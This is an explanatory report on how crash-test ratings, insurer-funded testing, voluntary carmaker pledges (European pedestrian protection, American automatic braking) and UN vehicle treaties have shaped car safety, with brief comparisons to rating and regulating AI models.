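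Who pays for crash tests affects which cars get tested. India's programme relies on carmakers to submit their models and pay for the tests, so a company can keep a weak car out. Global NCAP, a charity founded in 2011 to support programmes in poorer countries, buys cars without asking their makers. In 2014 it published crash tests of the basic versions of five popular small cars in India, and all five got zero stars. One was the Volkswagen Polo. Volkswagen soon stopped selling the Polo in India without airbags, and the version with two airbags earned four stars. As with stability control in Australia, the company already had the equipment but had left it out of cars sold in one market.

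China has two crash-test programmes. The company that runs C-NCAP also tests cars for government approval and does engineering work for carmakers, which gives it some reason to be lenient. Since 2017 Chinese insurers have backed a second programme, modelled on IIHS, that includes the small overlap test. American insurers designed that test for American roads, and within five years it was influencing cars built in China without any government having negotiated over it.

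### What insurers add

Car insurers and their associations provide all the funding for IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute. Insurers have a financial reason to fund crash tests because they pay when their customers crash, including for many of the people their customers hit. This gives insurers a broader interest in safety than car buyers have. Their interest is still limited because a policy pays injured strangers only up to a maximum amount, and many American states let drivers carry as little as $25,000 of coverage per injured person.

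Insurers also have claims data, which the Highway Loss Data Institute publishes by make and model. A laboratory crash can show what happens to the people in a car, but not how often that model crashes or what it costs to repair. Claims data show both, and they include minor collisions that the police never record. In Sweden, the insurer Folksam rates cars using data from real crashes. Its *Hur saker ar bilen 2015* (2015) rates 254 models using 178,000 crashes and the injuries of 50,000 people in front seats. Folksam needs years of crash data before it can rate a model, so the report gives Euro NCAP results for another 380 models.

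Insurers base premiums partly on claims. German insurers, for example, classify each model every year by its claims record, so a car that causes fewer claims becomes cheaper to insure. The saving on any one feature tends to be small. If automatic braking cuts the cost of claims by a tenth and the owner pays $800 a year for the relevant cover, the insurer can afford a discount of at most $80. Sensors behind a bumper or windscreen also make repairs more expensive, which can cancel part of the saving. A driver's age, address and record usually affect the price more than any single feature. Insurers have therefore probably changed more cars through the tests they fund than through discounts.

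### Whether better-rated cars protect people

A crash-test rating is useful only if cars that do well in the laboratory also protect people in real crashes. People who buy five-star cars may drive differently, which would distort a simple comparison of death rates. Swedish researchers partly avoid this problem by studying crashes between two cars, since both cars are then in the same collision. They count the crashes in which both drivers were injured (a), only the driver of the car under study (b) or only the other driver (c). The relative risk is (a + b)/(a + c). With 50, 70 and 100 crashes in the three groups, it is 120/150, or 0.8, which means that drivers of the car under study had a 20 percent lower risk of injury than the other drivers. Differences in weight between the cars need a separate correction.

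Lie and Tingvall (2002) found that cars with three or four Euro NCAP stars were about 30 percent safer in car-to-car collisions than cars with two stars or no rating, counting only severe and fatal injuries. They found no significant difference for minor injuries. They also cautioned that the result might not hold for individual models, although buyers use the ratings to choose between them.

*Developments in car crash safety* (Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, 2019), a much larger study by Folksam's head of road safety research and his colleagues, used 202,360 two-car crashes reported by Swedish police. Compared with two-star cars, five-star cars had a 22 percent lower risk of serious or fatal injury (plus or minus 4 points), a 40 percent lower risk of death (plus or minus 16) and a 42 percent lower risk of permanent impairment (plus or minus 4). Five-star cars are mostly newer designs,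 so some of the difference may come from improvements that the tests neither measured nor caused.

Pedestrian ratings also predicted injuries, but only on roads with low speed limits. Strandroth and colleagues, in *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, compared people hit by cars with medium pedestrian scores to people hit by cars with low scores. Where the speed limit was 50 km/h or less, the risk of permanent impairment was 17 to 38 percent lower for people hit by the medium-scoring cars, with the largest reduction for the worst injuries. The researchers found no significant reduction on faster roads.

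The American results vary a lot between tests. Drivers of cars rated good in the moderate overlap test are 46 percent less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of cars rated poor (IIHS, 2025). For the side test, the figure was 70 percent in left-side crashes, according to Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011), but that study included only vehicles with side airbags. The difference was much smaller for the small overlap test. IIHS compared driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for vehicle type, weight and the driver's age and sex, and found a 12 percent lower risk in cars rated good than in those rated poor. The risk in cars rated marginal was 5 percent lower than in those rated poor, but *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* reports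 that this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had to include every frontal crash because federal data do not identify small overlap crashes, so the effect is probably larger in the crashes that the test imitates.

IIHS (2026) estimates that its whole programme saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It compared death rates in cars rated good with those in lower-rated cars, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good cars had not risen. This calculation attributes the whole rise to the ratings. Federal rules on side impacts and roof strength tightened during the same period, and some carmakers would have strengthened their cars anyway, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit. IIHS also values the lives saved at $538 billion, a return of nearly 900 to one on the $600 million it received from insurers. That ratio leaves out what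 carmakers and their customers paid for the stronger cars.

### The Tsuru and the Versa

On 27 October 2016, Global NCAP, Latin NCAP and IIHS crashed two small Nissan saloons into each other at the IIHS laboratory in Virginia. Nissan built both cars in Mexico, the 2016 Versa for American buyers and the 2015 Tsuru for sale in Mexico. They collided head-on, with half of each car's front overlapping, at a combined speed of 129 km/h, according to Global NCAP (2016). The Tsuru had no airbags, and its structure collapsed around the driver. IIHS's *Crash test* reports that life-threatening injuries would have been highly likely for a real driver, whereas the Versa performed well.

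The Tsuru's design dated from 1992, and Autocar reported that the car had been involved in more than 4,000 deaths between 2007 and 2012. The crash between the Tsuru and a modern design showed Mexican buyers what the same company sold across the border, but a single crash cannot measure the general effect of safety rules.

The day before the crash, Nissan announced that it would stop making the Tsuru the following May. David Ward, Global NCAP's secretary general, credited Latin NCAP and Mexican consumers for the decision in Global NCAP's *Nissan Finally Take Zero Star Tsuru Out Of Production Following NCAP Campaign*. Motor1 noted that Nissan did not give the rating as its reason, and new Mexican equipment rules may also have played a part. Latin NCAP had given the car zero stars three years earlier, but it kept selling well because many buyers wanted the cheapest new car they could get, whatever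 its rating. Ward concluded in RoadSafe's *Zero Star Tsuru taken out of production* that countries need minimum crash regulations, which the United States had and Mexico did not yet apply.

### Designing to the test

Carmakers can improve a rating without making the car equally safe in crashes that nobody tests. IIHS found an example in its own small overlap test, which hit only the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver but many have no passenger. After the test began in 2012, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

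Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have been acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 than it had on the driver's side, and that the door opened. On the Rogue, the barrier went 10 inches further and tore off the pillar that holds the door hinges.

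The RAV4 and Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS suspected that their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver's side. Some of the smaller differences had innocent explanations, since brackets for the pedals and steering column stiffen the driver's side of any car, and two identical crashes never give identical results. IIHS had also encouraged companies to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly.

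The RAV4 and the CR-V both did well when the researchers repeated the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that carmakers sell many models worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run this test on the right-hand side of the car. No other organisation then ran the small overlap test, so companies had no reason to strengthen both sides for it. Separate national programmes cost carmakers money, but in this case they also made it harder to design for one narrow test. Proposals for rating AI models carry the same risk of developers designing for the test, since they may also know it in advance.

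IIHS responded in 2017 by rating the passenger's side too, using a nearly identical crash with a second dummy in the passenger seat, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). For 2018 it required an acceptable or good result for its highest award. By that April, five of seven small SUVs in a new round of tests were rated good on the passenger's side, FenderBender (2018) reported, and by 2023 practically every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides. IIHS needed to test only seven cars to find the weakness, but the passenger-side rating came five years after the first driver-side test.

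### Keeping the tests ahead of the cars

A test also stops being useful once every car passes it. Euro NCAP deals with this by changing its tests on a timetable it publishes years in advance. Its 2022 plan, *Vision 2030*, set out changes every three years from 2026. Carmakers can therefore see what a car still in development will need to earn five stars when it goes on sale. An old design can score much worse under newer tests. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005 and zero stars overall in 2017, when Fiat was still selling it.

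Euro NCAP often rewards a feature years before the law requires it. It began giving points for seat belt reminders in 2002, and European law required them in 2014. It added automatic braking to its ratings in 2014, and the law required it in new types of car in 2022. By the time regulators act, many carmakers have fitted the feature and know what it costs, which makes a requirement easier to pass.

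Euro NCAP's scoring also helped people outside the car. At first it gave cars separate pedestrian stars, which carmakers mostly ignored. In 1997, 70 percent of the cars it tested got two pedestrian stars and the rest got one. Ten years later, only 19 percent had reached three. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined pedestrian and occupant protection in one overall rating, so a company could no longer advertise five stars while neglecting pedestrians. The average pedestrian score rose from 16.8 points out of 36 that year to 19.1 the next. From 2012, a car needed 21 points for five stars. European law had started to require some pedestrian protection in 2005, so the new rating was not the only cause of the improvement.

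NHTSA has updated its programme much less often. It added stability control in 2011, when its own rule already covered nearly every new car. Most of the best-selling American models now have four or five stars, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*, so the ratings do little to distinguish them. In late 2024 NHTSA announced its first major changes in 16 years, planned for the 2026 model year. It would test pedestrian protection for the first time and add automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping and two blind-spot systems to the features it recommends.

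The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, asked in April 2025 to delay the rating changes by at least a year. It argued that companies could not redesign cars and buy test equipment in time, and that NHTSA had not published the procedures for the pedestrian tests. Shepardson reports in *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* that the group also warned that very few vehicles would qualify for the top ratings. In September 2025 NHTSA postponed the changes until the 2027 model year. It accepted the complaint about the missing procedures, but rejected the idea that most cars should pass at the start, because the programme exists to reward cars that exceed the legal minimum. Carmakers could still get credit for 2026 models that passed the new driver-assistance tests.

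NHTSA gives driver-assistance features a check mark instead of stars, and it relies largely on carmakers' statements that their systems pass. It says it chose ten models from the 2026 model year to verify. In defense of the check marks, the agency cites the share of vehicles with a forward collision warning that met its criteria, which rose from about 6 percent in 2011 to 92 percent in 2023. For automatic braking in an imminent crash, the share rose from under 5 percent in 2017 to over 80 percent of 2023 models. Most of these carmakers had also jointly promised in 2016 to fit automatic braking, so the check marks account for only part of that increase.

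The postponed changes have now taken effect. NHTSA published its first pedestrian test results on 18 September 2026. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed. A yellow box on each model's web page shows whether the model passed, failed, is waiting for a result or has no result because its maker submitted nothing. The result does not affect the car's star rating, so a model can fail the pedestrian test and still have five stars. Euro NCAP stopped giving separate pedestrian ratings in 2009.

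In August 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its plan to include pedestrian protection in an overall rating. PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary of the proposal, describes a two-year delay for the new overall rating and its window label, and a one-year delay for a rating of crash avoidance technology. The agency would also drop two older tests, which it believes have achieved their purpose, as TÜV Rheinland's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Removal of Dynamic Rollover Resistance Test* confirms. Carmakers want a more predictable programme, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked NHTSA to update the ratings on a regular schedule. Under the August proposal, the American ratings would not cover drowsy-driver detection until the 2036 model year, whereas Euro NCAP has given points for driver monitoring since 2023.

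## What happens when carmakers jointly promise a safety feature

In a joint promise, competing carmakers agree to fit a safety feature by the same date, so none has to bear the cost while its rivals avoid it. Crash-test ratings, by contrast, reward a carmaker for getting ahead of its rivals. Joint promises could help most with features that protect people outside the car, since buyers pay little for those. In 2001 carmakers from Europe, Japan and South Korea promised to make car fronts less dangerous to pedestrians, but the European Union replaced the promise with a law before the first test deadline. Twenty carmakers kept a 2016 promise to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB) to nearly all new light vehicles in the United States.

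### The European promise on pedestrians

Road accidents killed more than 8,000 pedestrians and cyclists a year in the European Union around 2000. The European Enhanced Vehicle-safety Committee, a group of researchers from several governments and the industry, had spent 22 years developing tests for car fronts. The European Commission had started work on a law more than once without finishing it. In December 2000 it gave carmakers until mid-2001 to offer a satisfactory promise, and kept drafting a directive (a European law that each member state must put into its own law) in case they did not.

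The European Commission's *Pedestrian protection* (2001) sets out what the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) agreed to do. New types of car would pass two tests from July 2005, and all new cars would pass them by 2012. From 2010, new types would pass all four of the committee's stricter tests or offer equal protection in another way, and all new cars would do the same by the end of 2014. The companies also promised to fit anti-lock brakes and daytime running lights on every new car, and to stop fitting rigid bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some off-road vehicles.

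The Commission planned to run a monitoring committee that included the industry, with independent laboratories doing the testing. If the committee could not agree, the Commission could report its own assessment to the European Parliament. There were no fines, but if companies broke the promise, the Commission would consider legislation.

ACEA's members sold over 80 percent of the cars and light vans in the European Union. The Japanese carmakers' association, JAMA, negotiated alongside the European and Korean associations and adopted identical terms within days, according to its *Japanese Auto Industry Commits to Improved Pedestrian Protection with the European Commission* (2001). Together, the three groups covered practically all cars and vans under 2.5 tonnes. The Japanese companies hoped that the four tests would become a world standard, and the United Nations vehicle forum later wrote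 a pedestrian safety rule, GTR 9.

The head test shows why companies wanted years to prepare. A machine fires a 3.5 kg dummy head at the bonnet at 35 km/h, and engineers convert its deceleration into an injury score. For a constant deceleration of a (in multiples of gravity) lasting t seconds, the score is t × a^2.5. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), which took its requirements from the promise, allowed a score of 1,000 on two-thirds of the bonnet and 2,000 on the rest. Stopping the head at a steady 100 g takes about a hundredth of a second and nearly 5 cm, and scores almost exactly 1,000. Most of the bonnet therefore needs at least that much room to bend before it hits the engine. Designers can plan for this gap in a new model but can rarely add it to an existing one.

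### Why Parliament wanted a law

The promise had opponents inside and outside the Commission. Most Commissioners disliked the voluntary approach, according to Agence Europe's *Commission divided on approach to adopt to improve pedestrian safety* (2001), and the Commission put off its decision until the European Parliament and national governments had given their views.

Much of the criticism was about using two tests instead of four in the first years. Safety and consumer groups said this would save 75 percent fewer lives than a law requiring all four, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the Commission communication ‘Pedestrian protection’* (2002). The British government similarly told the British parliament that the first stage would achieve about 25 percent of the expected reduction in deaths and 60 percent of the reduction in serious injuries (Hansard, 2001). It still supported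 the promise, because it thought this was the quickest way to get any worthwhile protection into new cars.

The four tests were also not guaranteed, because they depended on a feasibility study due in July 2004 and companies could replace them with other measures of equal effect. Supporters thought this left room for new technology, such as systems that prevent collisions, while opponents thought it would let carmakers evade their promise. The Parliament's environment committee unanimously urged the Commission to reject the promise, and its draftsman estimated that passing all four tests would cost at most €30 per car. *MEPs' Decision on Pedestrian Protection* (2002), from the European road safety group ETSC, warned that up to 2,000 lives a year were at stake.

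Members of Parliament also worried about companies that had not signed, such as accessory shops, which could go on selling bull bars even if carmakers stopped fitting them. Some of the other concessions added little, since anti-lock brakes were already spreading and some southern countries banned daytime running lights. In June 2002 Parliament supported the agreement but asked for a legal framework to reinforce it, as European Sources Online reports. The Commission decided that month to propose a law, which became Directive 2003/102/EC in November 2003.

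The directive made the tests part of type approval, so a company could not sell a new type of car that failed. Making the tests compulsory caused little delay. The law applied the two tests to new types from October 2005, three months later than the companies had promised, and set the final date for the four tests at September 2015 instead of the end of 2014. Companies needed years to redesign their cars either way. The negotiations probably also made the law easier to pass, because the industry had already accepted most of its technical content.

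But the directive kept the feasibility study. Bart Staes, a Green member who had drafted the environment committee's position, complained in *EP geeft auto-industrie voorrang op voetgangers* that Parliament had done the car industry a favour by rejecting stricter long-term requirements. In 2009 the Union replaced the directive with a regulation that relaxed the four tests and required brake assist, which adds braking force when a driver brakes in an emergency. The critics had been right to doubt the 2010 stage, which was weakened even after it became law.

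### The American pledge on automatic braking

NHTSA and IIHS negotiated the American pledge. Ten carmakers joined in September 2015 and ten more by March 2016. Together, these American, European, Japanese and Korean companies had more than 99 percent of the American market. Each promised automatic emergency braking (AEB) on at least 95 percent of the light vehicles (those with a maximum loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds) it built for the United States from September 2022 to August 2023. Cars with manual gearboxes had two more years, and vehicles of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds had three.

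The pass mark for automatic braking was low. According to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), a system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slowed by 10 mph in the faster test would pass but hit the target at 15 mph, with 36 percent of its original kinetic energy. A system that nearly stopped the car from 12 mph and did nothing at 25 mph would also pass. Systems did not have to detect pedestrians.

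The system also had to warn the driver. Volvo fitted low-speed AEB to all its passenger cars, but only 68 percent of its 2017 vehicles counted, because the others lacked the required warning.

Every year, companies reported to a public NHTSA file what share of their light vehicles met the terms of the pledge, and IIHS and NHTSA published the figures by company name. NHTSA published the first report, which covered vehicles built in the year to August 2017. The table gives the figures for eight of the companies.

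| Carmaker | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 96% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Toyota | 56% | 92% | 97% | 97% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Ford | 2% | 65% | 91% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| General Motors | 20% | 29% | 47% | 58% | 73% | 98% |
| Fiat Chrysler (Stellantis from 2021) | 6% | 10% | 14% | 43% | 96% | 96% |
| Mitsubishi | 3% | 5% | 39% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
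| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 75% | 99% |
| Porsche | 0% | 38% | 55% | 59% | 70% | 96% |

Luxury brands mostly led, as they had with stability control, but Toyota equipped far more cars than any of them, including 1.4 million in the first year. Ten companies had reached the target by August 2020, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Fiat Chrysler, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Mitsubishi had still equipped fewer than half of their cars. These five had not broken the pledge, because it had no intermediate targets, unlike the American stability control rule.

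Stellantis, the successor to Fiat Chrysler, went from 43 percent in 2021 to 96 percent in 2022. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each added about 25 percentage points in the final year. By August 2023 all twenty companies had reached 95 percent.

### Heavier vehicles and the estimated benefit

Progress was slower on heavier vehicles, such as large pickups and vans, which are particularly dangerous to other people. Only five of the companies made them for the American market. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had AEB on all of theirs, Ford on 78 percent, Stellantis on 47 percent and General Motors on 6 percent.

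General Motors had nevertheless already met the target for 2026, because the companies had promised to put AEB in 95 percent of all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds and set no separate figure for the heavy ones. A company that builds 100,000 vehicles, 4,000 of them heavy, would reach 96 percent by equipping all of its light vehicles and none of its heavy ones.

IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that all the companies had met this last target. Stellantis had raised its share of heavier vehicles with AEB to 100 percent. IIHS lists only two other companies at 100 percent, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan.

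IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, up from an earlier forecast of 28,000 and 12,000. Its own research had found that forward collision warning combined with AEB cut rear-end crashes by half, so preventing 42,000 crashes implies that about 84,000 would have happened without the equipment. The forecast is modest compared with the nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in the United States in 2019 alone, because new cars replace old ones slowly and many would have had AEB without the pledge.

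The forecast could still be wrong in either direction. A system that only just met the pass mark might not halve crashes, but by 2022 most standard systems earned the highest rating in the IIHS test, one level above what the pledge required, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022).

### Why the companies kept their word

With only twenty signatories, anyone could follow what each company was doing. The signatories covered almost the whole market, so a company that spent money on AEB faced few rivals that had made no such promise. The target was also easy to count, because a carmaker knows how many vehicles it has built and how many have a particular system. It could have argued for years about whether it had kept a promise to "improve braking safety". AI companies could argue in the same way about a promise to make their models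 safe, unless it specified something that outsiders could count.

Publishing the results by name put pressure on the companies at the bottom. In 2020 the testing magazine Consumer Reports, which helped to monitor the pledge, called on the laggards, "especially Fiat Chrysler", to explain how they would catch up. The share of Fiat Chrysler's cars with automatic braking tripled the next year and more than doubled the year after. Publicity may have had only a small part in this, because the deadline was approaching and IIHS was giving its safety awards only to cars with good automatic braking, which gave companies a commercial reason to fit it.

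Both promises came with a threat of law, although the threat was more explicit in Europe. In the United States, Congress ordered NHTSA in November 2021 to require AEB, when eight of the twenty companies had not yet reached 95 percent. Companies plan equipment well ahead, so Stellantis must have prepared most of its 2022 increase before Congress acted. But the coming requirement gave the last few companies less reason to break their promise, since they would soon have to fit the equipment anyway.

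The checks were weaker than those planned in Europe. Carmakers certified their own systems, much as they do under American law, but no regulator could order a recall if a certification was wrong. They could also stop reporting once they reached 95 percent. Honda passed the target in 2021, then fell to 93 percent in 2022 because of supply problems. The public knew this only because Honda kept reporting. BMW and Tesla did not submit a report that year.

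### Whether the pledge delayed a better rule

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in 2023 that the pledge had made AEB standard "years before there was a legal mandate". NHTSA had predicted in 2016 that the pledge would be three years faster than a regulation. Consumer advocates considered the pledge weak and unenforceable, and in January 2016 they petitioned NHTSA for a regulation. The petitioners included Joan Claybrook, who had also objected to the stability control standard. NHTSA rejected the petition a year later, partly because it expected the pledge and its own crash-test ratings to work sooner.

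The refusal shows that the pledge helped delay a rule, but it is harder to say how much time the public lost. Stability control became mandatory on all new cars about six years after Congress ordered a rule. At the same pace, an AEB rule begun in January 2016 would have covered all new cars by early 2022, slightly before the pledge did. But AEB was less mature than stability control had been, and the administration that took office in 2017 wanted fewer regulations. The pledge therefore probably got basic AEB into cars sooner than a rule would have, though the critics have a better case on the pass mark.

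In the same period, other governments agreed on a stricter standard, UN Regulation 152, which WP.29 adopted in June 2019 for cars and light vans. It requires a car to avoid hitting a stationary car at up to about 40 km/h (25 mph). The most the American pledge required at that speed was a 10 mph reduction. The UN regulation also requires the car to reduce the speed of the impact at up to 60 km/h, and it includes a pedestrian test. Japan began requiring AEB on new domestic models in November 2021. The European Union applied its requirement to new types in July 2022 and to all new cars in July 2024, about a year after the American pledge was complete.

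American regulators later went much further. FMVSS 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires AEB that works at up to 90 mph. In tests at up to 62 mph, a car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead (NHTSA, 2024). A car has about six times as much energy at 62 mph as at 25 mph. The car must also stop for pedestrians, including in the dark, and must not brake sharply in two tests where there is nothing to hit. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year.

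In the text of its rule, which is attached to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025), NHTSA explained why it went beyond the pledge. About 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB, but the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at speeds above the 25 mph that the pledge covered. The agency also doubted that the market would spread pedestrian detection as quickly, because it protects people outside the car. It wrote that voluntary measures are meant to supplement its standards, not replace them.

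The Alliance had asked NHTSA to relax the rule by allowing contact at low speeds and letting a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven attempts. It argued that one car passing some of the time did not prove that every model could comply. It also said NHTSA's 2023 tests did not support the rule, because carmakers had designed the tested cars only to meet the 2016 pledge. That second argument gives some support to the critics' view that a low pass mark can hold back engineering, although many of the cars on sale did better than the pledge required.

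NHTSA rejected these requests in November 2024. It replied that one car could meet the requirements without having been designed to, and that this car cost less than the market average. It also cited IIHS tests at 43.5 mph, in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target every time rose from 10 percent for 2023 models to 56 percent for 2024 models. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Alliance's president called the decision disastrous and said the rule would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers.

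In January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The next month the new administration had the case paused while it reconsidered the standard, and the case was still on hold in April 2026. Neither the lawsuit nor the pause changed the deadline, which remained September 2029 for large manufacturers and September 2030 for small ones.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. Its administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites early tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency also asked for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and how often the systems brake without cause, so it may change more than the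 dates.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. This alliance of safety groups and insurers argues that an industry with AEB on 90 percent of its new cars should be able to comply in three years. But most of those systems only had to meet the pledge, so the 90 percent figure is weak evidence of how many could stop from 62 mph or detect a pedestrian at night. The improvement between 2023 and 2024 models better supports the advocates' case. IIHS, which helped negotiate the pledge, also wanted a faster rule. Harkey said in May 2024 that even the wait until 2029 was unnecessary (Carrier Management, 2024). The public has 60 days from the proposal's formal publication to comment on it, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

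## How the United Nations vehicle forum makes shared rules

Japan and the European Union based their automatic braking requirements on UN Regulation 152, which government and industry experts wrote at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) in Geneva. Members of the forum's 1958 Agreement accept each other's approvals. Members of its 1998 Agreement, including the United States and China, promise little more than to consider a rule seriously. In June 2026 the forum used both agreements to adopt safety requirements for driverless cars.

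### How a proposal becomes a rule

European vehicle experts began meeting in June 1952 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which was created after the war to help rebuild Europe. Their working party became the World Forum in 2000, after countries from other continents had joined. The group has included political rivals from early on. Hungary was one of the first five countries to sign the 1958 Agreement, the Soviet Union joined in 1986, and the United Nations still lists both Russia and Ukraine as members.

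Any UN member country may take part, and the meetings are open to the public. Carmakers, suppliers and motoring clubs attend through international associations, which may speak but not vote. UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), the forum's own guide, says that between six and fifteen such organisations usually attend a session. They supply test data, sometimes pay for new tests and occasionally draft a rule. This gives carmakers considerable influence, because they own the prototypes and test tracks, and officials from a small country may have no data of their own to compare with theirs.

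A new rule starts as a written proposal. A steering committee checks that it fits the forum's purposes, and if the forum takes it on, one of six specialist working parties develops the text. One working party deals with crash protection, another with lighting, and a third, known as GRVA, with automated vehicles. The forum created GRVA in 2018 by converting its working party on brakes. Each working party meets twice a year and the forum three times, so much of the drafting happens between sessions in smaller informal groups. The experts must consider what technology is available and what each level of strictness would cost and achieve.

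The forum can send a text back for more work. Once the forum is satisfied, government representatives vote on the text in the committee that runs the relevant treaty. They can put the same text to both treaties' committees, and it may pass in one even if it fails in the other.

### What members promise under each treaty

To get a headlamp approved under the 1958 Agreement, the supplier applies to the approval authority in a member country, say Italy, and a laboratory tests the lamp under the UN Regulation on headlamps. If the lamp passes, the supplier marks each copy with an E and Italy's number, 3. Every other member that applies the regulation must then allow the lamp on its market "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". This worked only for parts and systems until July 2018, when UN Regulation 0 let authorities approve whole passenger cars in the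 same way.

A country that applies a UN Regulation does not have to make the equipment compulsory. It may keep its own rule, as long as it accepts UN approval as an alternative. The treaty therefore opens markets more reliably than it spreads safety equipment. This is why governments could share a text on stability control and still differ on whether cars needed it. The European Union went further, repealing more than 50 of its own directives and replacing them with UN Regulations, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026).

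| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 60, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China | 40, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and India |
| Votes needed | Four-fifths of those present and voting; more than one-fifth of members can still block the rule in the next six months | No objection from any member present and voting |
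| May a country decline the rule? | Yes, rule by rule | Yes |
| What a yes vote requires | Nothing in itself; the rule applies to every member that does not opt out | The country must put the rule through its own rule-making process and report each year until it decides |
| Mutual recognition of approvals | Yes, among members that apply the same rule | No |

The voting rule in the 1958 Agreement favours the European Union, which can cast a vote for each of its 27 member states. A proposal needs four-fifths of the votes cast, so if countries cast 40 votes, it needs 32, and the Union needs only five votes besides its own. No proposal can pass if the Union casts all 27 votes against it, because that would take 108 votes in favour and the treaty has only 60 members.

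Countries can join while accepting few regulations or none. Australia, South Korea, Thailand and Viet Nam all joined without accepting any, and Japan started with five. A member can add a regulation with 60 days' notice or drop one with a year's notice. Membership is therefore a weak sign of what a country requires, but this flexibility lets a government start with few rules and add more as its industry and laboratories catch up.

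Mutual recognition also depends on trust in foreign officials. All approvals are legally equal, but parts buyers have long trusted a German approval mark more than some others. If a country finds that an approved product breaks the rules, it must notify the authority that approved it. That authority has three months, or six if no other member objects, to get the fault corrected or withdraw the approval. Other countries may ban the product in the meantime if the fault breaches the technical requirements.

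### Why the United States wanted a second treaty

The United States belongs to UNECE and could have joined the 1958 Agreement. The forum's guide says only that the later 1998 Agreement suits countries that are not ready or not able to accept each other's approvals. The obstacle is fairly clear from American law. A foreign approval cannot replace the manufacturer's own certification, and NHTSA does not issue approvals that other countries could accept in return.

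The treaty recognises self-certification as an alternative to type approval, so countries that use it can join, as South Korea did in 2004. The distribution of votes probably also discouraged the United States from joining. In 1998 the European Union could cast a vote for each of its 15 members, while the United States would have had only one. It had a very large market and a complete set of rules, so it had little reason to accept that.

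Carmakers, however, were paying to design and test cars for two sets of rules. The United States, Japan and the European Community therefore led negotiations on a treaty that would produce common technical texts without changing how each country approved cars. The United States was the first to sign, on 25 June 1998. China joined in October 2000, less than two months after the treaty took effect, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles*.

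UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998) makes a shared rule hard to pass and does not require countries to adopt it once it passes. One country can block a global technical regulation (GTR) by objecting, but it must explain its reasons in writing within 60 days or its vote counts as a yes. A country that votes in favour must submit the GTR to its normal rule-making process and "seek to make a final decision expeditiously", but it may decide against adopting the GTR if it explains why. If it has not decided after a year, it must send the United Nations a progress report, and another every year after that. The treaty sets no final deadline and no penalty.

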